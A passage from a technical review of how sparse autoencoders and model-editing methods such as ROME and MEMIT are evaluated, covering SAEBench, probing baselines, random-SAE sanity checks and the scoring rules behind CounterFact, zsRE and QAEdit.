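Sparse probing measures decodability, so a mechanistic benchmark had adopted the kind of score that probing researchers use. SCR and TPP involve interventions, but they measure the effect on a probe rather than on the model's output. Unlearning and RAVEL test the model's own answers.

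Karvonen and colleagues ran the eight tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five tests at common sparsity levels but reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so anyone choosing a design by reconstruction alone would have rejected them. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretation but made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

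SAEBench does not combine its test results into a single score, because the tests use different scales, have different amounts of noise and matter to different users. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls SAEBench the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and papers on new training methods, such as *C²R* (2026), report its measures as evidence of improvement.

### SAE probes against tuned baselines

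If an SAE's latents are the concepts a model uses, they should make some practical task easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea with probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and took activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

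The baselines were five kinds of classifier, each tuned and trained on the raw activations. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. Every probe was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

With so many datasets, SAE probes were bound to beat the other methods on a few by luck. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes would have slightly lowered the average test score.

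That test was hard for SAEs to win. The latents come from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and a baseline with enough examples can learn what it needs directly. The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful when data was poor, and tried four such conditions:

- They trained on as few as two examples.
- They made one class much rarer than the other.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
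- They tested on examples unlike the training data, such as translations.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three, and often did worse than logistic regression in the fourth. An SAE can fail on unfamiliar text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

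In 2024, an Anthropic team reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. The team took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this pooling to 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. But the baseline still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

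The same thing happened to some of their own early findings. A latent that responds to ungrammatical text led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but they later found that logistic regression could identify the same errors. The single SAE latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on examples whose labels a majority of three large language models rejected.

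Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is a proxy, and that even the model's true features might help a probe only a little. Their comparison of eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 is more awkward for SAE designers, because newer designs did only slightly better at probing and the trend was not statistically significant.

### Partly random SAEs

Probing researchers had tested their method on untrained networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did something similar by making parts of the SAE random. They began with synthetic data so that they knew the true features, building each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Then they trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and L0.

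In the first version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match in the dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers attribute TopK's result to its strict limit on each activation, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

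The second version was closer to real models, with a few common features and many rare ones. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. Missing a rare feature adds very little to the average error, so an SAE can miss thousands of them and still get a respectable score.

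No list of true features exists for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had its dictionary directions fixed at random values. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The third had random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. If the usual scores reflect what an SAE has learned, these versions should score much worse.

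The best restricted version came close on three tests. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which is the RAVEL test. These aren't all results for the same SAE, however, as the averages for BatchTopK in Gemma-2-2B show:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
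| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The version with the best causal editing score was worse at sparse probing, and the version with the best probing score was much worse at causal editing. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

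The probing gap between trained and random SAEs is also proportionally larger when measured against a stronger baseline than guessing, which scores 0.50. Karvonen and colleagues found that a probe limited in the same way to entries of the raw activation scored 0.65 at this layer. The trained SAE scored about 0.07 above that, and the best random version about 0.04.

The SAE whose directions are kept near their random starting points can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature, and the encoder is free to learn. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves much less room to learn, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The evidence supports the claim that an SAE can come close to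 normal scores on these tests with directions that have barely moved from their random starting points, but not the broader claim that training makes no difference.

On real activations, restricted versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one. The scores therefore can't separate trained TopK from restricted TopK very well, so they can't show how many real features TopK recovers. This means the result doesn't support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's advantage in the synthetic data was an artifact of the set-up. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

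### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the benchmark's measures directly. Chanin is one of SAEBench's authors. The audit covers five of its tests and a later addition called sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five. It asks three things of each test:

1. Does the same SAE get the same score when only the test's random seed changes?
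2. In synthetic data with known features, do better SAEs get higher scores?
3. Does the score rise as an SAE trains, and can it tell different SAEs apart?

Some tests are much noisier than others. With one run each and a probe limited to one latent, two SAEs' scores must differ by at least 0.004 on sae-probes for the difference to be reliable, and by at least 0.035 on the original version. For TPP with 50 latents deleted, the threshold is 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

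Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, then checked whether each test gave higher scores to SAEs whose directions more closely matched the true ones. Sparse probing did this reasonably well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the relevant tasks. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting of 10 deleted latents. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 deleted latents but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score lower. Even with 10, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

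SCR and TPP also did badly on the third question. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

The other tests could separate very different SAEs but had trouble with similar ones. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, three times each, and compared them on 34 scores from the benchmark. Only seven scores varied between versions by clearly more than chance would produce. These were four basic scores such as explained variance, the sae-probes scores with one and five latents, and one of the RAVEL scores. Designers usually compare SAEs that are about this similar, so much of the apparent progress on the other 27 scores could be noise.

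Sae-probes held up best overall, which Chanin attributes to its many datasets and more careful tuning. But in another experiment, Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's dictionary so that each latent was paired with the wrong direction, and the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. The automated interpretation score also stayed the same, at 0.790, because both scores depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and the scores for SCR and TPP, the two tests that Chanin rejects, fell to about zero.

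Most of the scores that separate similar SAEs most reliably can fail to reveal a bad dictionary. Explained variance is very consistent, but in synthetic experiments by Korznikov and colleagues it was about 71% whether an SAE recovered 7% of the features or 43%. Sparse probing has a related problem when scores are near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every SAE in Chanin's synthetic test identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the match between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

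The audit covers less than the benchmark. Chanin trained SAEs on only one language model, and the synthetic test can't cover automated interpretation or RAVEL, which need real text or a real model. Chanin also left out absorption because it diagnoses a specific fault. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore recommends keeping SAEBench's individual measurements, with their uncertainty, but not treating its overall ranking as validated. By that standard, Matryoshka's good results on absorption and RAVEL still count in its favor, but its SCR and TPP results no longer do.

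### Looking for concepts nobody has named

After a series of negative results, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this pessimism is too broad. In the tasks where SAEs lost to simpler methods, the researcher specified a concept in advance and asked the method to detect it, remove it or make the model talk about it. For a known concept with labelled examples, an ordinary probe is a natural choice, and prompting is often enough to steer a model's output.

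An SAE can also help someone who doesn't know which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on news headlines. A probe for surprise needs labels for surprise, so the researcher must already have thought of it. An SAE trained on text needs no labels and produces thousands of latents. The researcher can pick out those that predict clicks and have a language model describe them. Peng and colleagues also cite work that uses SAE-like methods to study what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

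Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, yet responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later reached the same conclusion by running a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing where it was most active, so the SAE wasn't strictly necessary. But they point out that a single classifier gives only one broad direction to inspect, while an SAE splits the signal into many.

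The critiques don't apply to this use as long as the researcher treats a latent as a suggestion and tests it separately. A proposed cause of clicks has to predict clicks on new headlines, and a proposed step in a model's reasoning has to hold up when the researcher intervenes on the model. If the suggestion passes, it doesn't matter whether the latent was one of the model's true features or how much variance the SAE explained.

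An SAE can score well and still miss most rare features, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats its dictionary as an inventory of what a model represents. If an auditor searches an SAE for a latent about deceiving users and finds none, the model may still represent deception. A latent that the auditor does find may be unreliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that latents in TopK SAEs, mostly those for rare features, can look interpretable on the texts that activate them most yet fail to respond when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. SAEs trained from different random seeds also learn substantially different features.

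Discovery also needs its own baselines. Korznikov and colleagues found that some latents in their partly random SAEs had sensible descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. They didn't test whether such an SAE could also suggest good explanations for clicks on headlines. If it could, the SAE's success would come from having thousands of candidates to choose from, and would be little evidence of what the model represents.

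## How model editing defined a successful edit

Researchers who edit models usually report three scores: efficacy on the prompt used for the edit, generalization to reworded prompts, and specificity for knowledge that should stay the same. These scores were developed for correcting a model without retraining it. Different papers calculate them in different ways.

### From patching mistakes to editing facts

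*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) addressed mistakes in networks already in use, such as a bad translation that gets someone arrested. Developers could retrain the network, which takes a lot of computation, or keep a lookup table of corrections, which fails when the wording changes. The paper proposed training a network so that a few steps of gradient descent could correct it later. It required an edit to be reliable (it fixes the mistake), local (it changes other predictions as little as possible) and efficient.

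They tested this on a small image classifier with 1,000 separate edits, each assigning a random label to one test image. The success rate was the share of edits that worked within ten steps. Drawdown, their score for locality, was the average change in the classifier's error rate on the whole test set. With ordinary training and plain gradient descent, 98.8% of edits succeeded and drawdown was 3.8 percentage points. With the new training and a better update rule, every edit succeeded and drawdown fell to 0.86 points.

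Drawdown can miss damage, because an edit that fixes errors on ten images and causes errors on ten others leaves the error rate unchanged. The researchers had criticized lookup tables for failing on reworded inputs, but neither of their scores tested whether an edit carried over to another version of the input.

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a separate network to predict the weight changes for a given edit, so the language model itself needs no special training. In their example, a model names "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the edit changes the answer to "Windhoek". Equivalence accuracy measures whether the model also gives the new answer to paraphrases of the question. Retain accuracy measures how often it gives the same answers as before to other questions. They wanted to preserve even the wrong answers to those questions,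 because a company may already have tested how its model behaves.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced MEND, which trains small networks to turn the weight change that fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one. For a single example, the fine-tuning gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, so MEND's networks can work on those vectors instead of the whole matrix. This makes the method practical for large models.

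### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

ROME needs no trained editor, because it calculates the new weights directly. In the MLP that it edits, the first half produces an activation $k$, the key, and the matrix $W$ turns it into the MLP's output, the value $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activations inside the MLP at the last token. The average is the key $k_*$.
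2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also tries to preserve the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. It changes $W$ so that the key $k_*$ produces exactly $v_*$, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

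The matrix $C$ summarizes which keys are common in Wikipedia text. The added term is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. The formula also gives the effect on any other key $k$:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with the Space Needle's key. If it is 0, the value under $k$ does not change, and if it is 0.3, the value shifts by 30% of the change made for the Space Needle. An edit is therefore most likely to damage facts about subjects similar to the one edited.

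Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, which they chose using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. An edit took about two seconds. The safeguard in the second step sometimes failed. For example, after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

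ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), also led by Kevin Meng, introduced MEMIT, which can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. MEMIT spreads the changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update to each layer as

$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^T\,(C + KK^T)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the new keys and those of $M$ are their target values. ROME forces its one new pair to match exactly, while MEMIT balances errors on the new pairs against errors on the old ones. Both methods write facts in one direction only. Teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple doesn't teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook.

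### The two standard datasets

zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) began as a question-answering dataset, and De Cao and colleagues were the first to use it for editing facts. One record asks when the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned. It supplies the answer (1958), a rewording of the question and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia. The answers are true, so a model may know some of them before the edit. The unrelated questions are also a weak test of damage. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that every editor scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on them, and the unedited model scored 24.2%.

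They built CounterFact to be harder. Its 21,919 records ask the editor to insert false statements, which the model is unlikely to believe already, and the questions that test for damage are about similar subjects. Here is one record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Gazi University |
| Relation | Location of headquarters |
| True object | Ankara |
| False object | Glasgow |
| Edit prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
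| Paraphrases | "Gazi University is headquartered in"; "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in" |
| Neighbouring subjects | AnadoluJet, TRT Avaz, TRT Haber, Agricultural Bank, Turkish Historical Society, Turkish Red Crescent, National Intelligence Organization, and the football clubs Gençlerbirliği and MKE Ankaragücü |
| Prompts for longer text | For example, "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" |

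The neighbouring subjects all have their headquarters in Ankara, and the edited model should still place them there. These are some of the results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
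| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. MEND's three scores have an ordinary average of 67.5, but their harmonic mean is 14.9 because MEND also changed the model's answers for nearly all the neighbours. ROME's advantage over fine-tuning is mostly in specificity, which the unrelated questions in zsRE could hardly detect.

### One name, three calculations

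The unedited model's efficacy of 22.2% may look odd for a test built on false facts. It is that high because CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the model gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. If $P'$ is a probability after the edit, the rule is

$$P'(\text{Glasgow}) > P'(\text{Ankara})$$

Generalization applies the same rule to the paraphrases. Specificity reverses the rule for the neighbours, so Ankara should remain more probable than Glasgow. On zsRE, the new object has to be the model's top prediction.

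Hase and colleagues used CounterFact but replaced its rules with scores that normally run from 0 to 1. With $p$ as the probability of the false object before the edit and $p'$ as its probability afterwards, their scores for the edit prompt and for a neighbour are

$$\text{rewrite} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}, \qquad \text{neighbourhood} = 1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

The rewrite score is the share of the possible gain that the edit achieved, and the paraphrase score is calculated the same way. A neighbourhood score of 1 means the edit didn't change the false object's probability for the neighbour.

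Suppose an edit to the Gazi University record produced these invented probabilities:

| Prompt about | Object | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazi University | Ankara | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gazi University | Istanbul | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Gazi University | Glasgow | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| AnadoluJet | Ankara | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| AnadoluJet | Istanbul | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| AnadoluJet | Glasgow | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The three calculations give different verdicts:

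| Calculation | Did the edit work? | Is the neighbour intact? |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Yes, 0.25 > 0.20 | Yes, 0.30 > 0.20 |
| Top prediction, as on zsRE | No, the model answers "Istanbul" | No, the model answers "Istanbul" |
| Hase and colleagues | 0.24 / 0.99 = 0.24 | 1 − 0.19 / 0.99 = 0.81 |

The edit fully succeeds by CounterFact's rule, but the model would answer "Istanbul" if asked where the university is. The stricter rule, however, would fail a good edit if the model's top prediction after "is in" were "the", as in "the city of Glasgow".

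The choice of rule for judging an edit successful can matter a good deal. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated reasoning questions. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, efficacy fell by 30.1 percentage points on zsRE but only 4.8 on CounterFact. They think this is probably because CounterFact's rule is easier to satisfy, although the two datasets also contain different facts.

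Their paper may count success on CounterFact in two different ways. It reports that 22.4% of the successful edits failed after the fine-tuning. Since 99.1% of edits had succeeded beforehand, that loss would have lowered efficacy by at least 21 points, but the reported drop is 4.8.

### How the scores became defaults

The terms were still unsettled in 2023. Two surveys, *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) and *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (2023), repeated requirements from De Cao and colleagues, who used "generality" to mean that an editor works on models that have had no special training. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) listed reliability, generality and locality, the names that many later papers use. In those papers, generality means that an edit still holds when the prompt is reworded.

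Researchers got a protocol to copy from a 2023 survey by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues, the same Zhejiang group's *Comprehensive Study* in 2024 and the group's EasyEdit toolkit. Cheng and colleagues take their formulas from the ROME paper and Yao's survey. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) cites the *Comprehensive Study* for the standard protocol, follows EasyEdit's scoring and runs five of the rival editors in its comparison with EasyEdit's code and published settings. Because EasyEdit supplies both the rival methods and the scores, it makes it easy for researchers to keep using the same scores.

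EasyEdit's traditional protocol adds another calculation. It gives partial credit for each token of the answer, and it supplies the correct earlier tokens as it goes, a practice called teacher forcing. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_m$, the score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_v P'(v \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) = y_t\right]$$

Cheng and colleagues describe an edit that should have changed a cricketer's date of birth to 12 May 1977, but the model answered "1 May 1977". If each word were one token, EasyEdit would mark "1" wrong, then supply the correct "12" before the model predicted the next token, a method called teacher forcing. A model that then predicted "May" and "1977" would get two of three tokens right and score 67% for a wrong date. Jeong and colleagues note that teacher forcing can overstate success, and they also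 report results without it.

Jeong and colleagues use this token score on both CounterFact and zsRE. Before any edits, Llama 3 8B scored 0.87% on CounterFact. Llama 2 scored 20% in the study by Cheng and colleagues, who used the original rule. The models differ, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the different scoring rules. Both papers would still describe their figures as the share of CounterFact edits that succeeded.

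Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, define success on the same dataset as an output equal to the new object. The names vary too:

| Paper | New answer to the edit prompt | New answer to a rewording | Other knowledge unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinitsin and colleagues | Reliability | Not scored | Locality |
| De Cao and colleagues | Reliability | Consistency | Reliability |
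| Meng and colleagues | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
| Jeong and colleagues | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
| Jung and colleagues | Reliability | Generality | Locality |

Newer work keeps the three scores but sometimes broadens them. The benchmark *UniEdit* (2025) tests generality on a range of questions related to the edit. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes questions whose answers follow logically from the new fact.

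For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues also scored how fluent the edited model's longer texts were and how well they fitted the new fact, but none of the 2026 papers by Cheng, Jeong and Jung and their colleagues uses either score. Jeong and colleagues instead add the average score on five general benchmarks, to check that thousands of edits haven't ruined the model.

They summarize the results with an ordinary average, though they don't use it to choose their settings. One rival editor kept only 1.87% of Llama 3's predictions on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, yet its scores for reliability, generalization and locality averaged 49.85. The harmonic mean of the three would have been about 5.

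### A practical test used for a scientific claim

The three scores suit someone who wants to correct a model with little compute, because that person can check everything that matters from the model's output. Sinitsin and colleagues made no claim about where a network stores facts. De Cao and colleagues suggested that their editor could act as a "probe" for the components that control a fact, but called that analysis very limited.

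Meng and colleagues were more interested in how models store facts than in repairing models, and did not intend ROME as a practical method for large-scale use. They believed that inserting a fact with good generalization and specificity would demonstrate a detailed understanding of the storage mechanism, so they used scores designed for repair as evidence about storage.

Jung and colleagues' LightEdit gets good scores without changing the model's weights. It keeps new facts in an external memory, adds the relevant ones to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. On CounterFact, it scored 99.7% for reliability, 81.4% for generality and 97.8% for locality. Changing the answers this way may be enough for a company with an outdated chatbot, even though the old fact is still in the weights.

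## What editing scores leave out

The three standard scores cover the edited statement, rewordings of it and a sample of other facts, but not what follows from the new fact. Several critics also argue that the scores are a poor guide even to what they cover, because the usual test conditions are much easier than ordinary use.

### Consequences and side effects

When a model is edited to say that Keir Starmer has replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, its answer about the prime minister's spouse should change too. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) uses this example to explain MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, which take two or more facts to answer. Another benchmark, RippleEdits, tests a wider range of consequences, or "ripple effects", and checks facts that the edit should leave unchanged.

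In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, the edited models gave the right new answer for 62.5% of facts that should have changed, but lost the right answer for 64.7% of facts that should have stayed the same.

These figures depend heavily on the scoring. Huang and colleagues report 60.5% for ROME on related facts. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, scored generated text for 100 edits, restoring the model's weights after each ROME edit. ROME got 13.1% on RippleEdits, compared with 7.4% for the unedited model. Pohl and colleagues also scored generated text, but their GPT-J got 54.3% unedited, which was higher than its score with any of the four editors they tried. One reason is probably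 that RippleEdits includes questions whose answers shouldn't change, which an unedited model gets right by design. An average over all the questions can therefore favor a model that hasn't been edited.

Editing can also harm abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Pohl and colleagues found little change on most general language tasks, but clear damage on two, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested AlphaEdit, a 2025 editor designed to preserve stored knowledge, and found that general benchmark scores fell steadily as edits accumulated. Testing only a few neighbouring facts can easily miss such damage.

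### The same edits under an ordinary test

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing could correct models' real mistakes. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. For each model, they kept only the questions it got wrong. They edited the right answer to each question into a fresh copy of the model, then asked the question again. Across six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, the edited models were right 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier papers.

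The average combines very different results. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, scored highest at 61.1%, followed by ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%. MEND scored 33.3%. WISE and GRACE, two newer methods that store edits in added components, scored 21.6% and 1.2%.

QAEdit's questions were not the main reason for the drop. When Yang and colleagues scored QAEdit in the usual way, the average across three models was 95.6%, and when they scored the older datasets in the ordinary way, success fell to 43.8% on zsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact. They identified four differences between the two procedures:

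1. The usual editing test gives the model the bare question, exactly as in the edit. The ordinary test puts an instruction before it.
2. The usual test uses teacher forcing, so the model always sees the correct earlier tokens. In the ordinary test, it continues from its own words.
3. The usual test cuts the output at the length of the correct answer. The ordinary test lets the model write until it produces a stopping signal, such as a full stop or a new line.
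4. The usual score is the share of tokens that match. In the ordinary test, another language model judges whether the whole answer is right.

Teacher forcing can give a high score even to an edit that failed. Suppose an edit should make a model say that somebody works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the edit fails and the model would still answer "Carnegie Mellon University". If each word is one token, the test goes like this:

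| Answer so far, supplied by the test | Model's next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Carnegie | Massachusetts |
| Massachusetts | Institute | Institute |
| Massachusetts Institute | of | of |
| Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology |

A failed edit can score 75% if the test supplies the correct earlier words before each prediction. For example, an edit might be meant to change a person's employer to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but the model still predicts "Carnegie" as the first word. The test then replaces "Carnegie" with "Massachusetts", and the model gets the other three words right. Those words can be predicted from the ones before them without knowing where the person works. If the model had continued from "Carnegie", it would have matched none of the four words.

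To see how much each difference mattered, Yang and colleagues varied them on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. Their results can be put in a sequence where each row changes one more thing (all figures are percentages):

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
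| A language model judges the answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Model decides when to stop | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Instruction before the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize teacher forcing most, but the cut-off inflated these scores more. The size of each effect depends on the order of the changes. With the instruction in place from the start, teacher forcing accounts for 8 to 38 points, but the cut-off still matters more for every editor except GRACE, whose score is already near zero by the time the cut-off is removed.

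The cut-off matters because edited models often keep generating text after the correct answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly gave the date of April Fools' Day as April 1st, but added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Yang and colleagues count both as errors. That is reasonable for judging whether an edited model is fit for use, but the first edit did insert the name. The 38.5% figure therefore doesn't separate edits that failed to insert the fact from edits that inserted it but damaged the model's ability to end a sentence.

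Cutting off an edited model's output before scoring it can hide worse problems than repetition. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) includes a case in which the edited model first stated the new fact, then retracted it and answered from its original knowledge.

### A thousand edits to one model

A company that corrects a chatbot by editing would make many edits to the same model. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, made one at a time, average success under the ordinary test was 9.3% across three models. The paper's text calls this the average without FT-M, but the detailed results give 9.3% only with FT-M included. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other methods about 3%. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer in the test, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

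MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, as its designers intended, but still stayed below 30%. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Later edits disrupted earlier ones, and new edits became less likely to work.

The usual scoring also shows much of this collapse. After the 1,000 edits on Llama 2, ROME scored 11.4% and MEMIT 5.7%. The problem is mainly that researchers usually test each edit on a fresh copy of the model, and less the score itself.

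### Negated questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested edited models on negation, which is simpler than multi-hop reasoning. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They gave the edited model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still answered "English". They also tried the reverse, editing in the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English and then asking what it is.

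They tested nine editors on two models, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. To keep later batches from erasing earlier ones, they added the earlier edits to the knowledge that each editor tries to protect. These are MEMIT's results on Llama 3 8B, as the percentage of prompts for which the model gave the new answer:

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
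|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

Liu and colleagues write that the results in the different conditions "differed only marginally". That is fair for zsRE, but the negation lowered the figure by 29 points on CounterFact and removed nearly all of the wrong answers on Wiki-CounterFact. The results in the last column are harder to dismiss, because on three of the datasets, telling the model that a statement was false made it assert the statement about 80% of the time.

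This may happen because these editors change what the model computes at the last token of the subject, "Darrieux". That token comes before "is not", and information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model computes the same thing there with or without the negation. Later parts of the network would have to use the "not" to block the new answer, and nothing in the edit trains them to do so. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a shortcut from the name to the answer.

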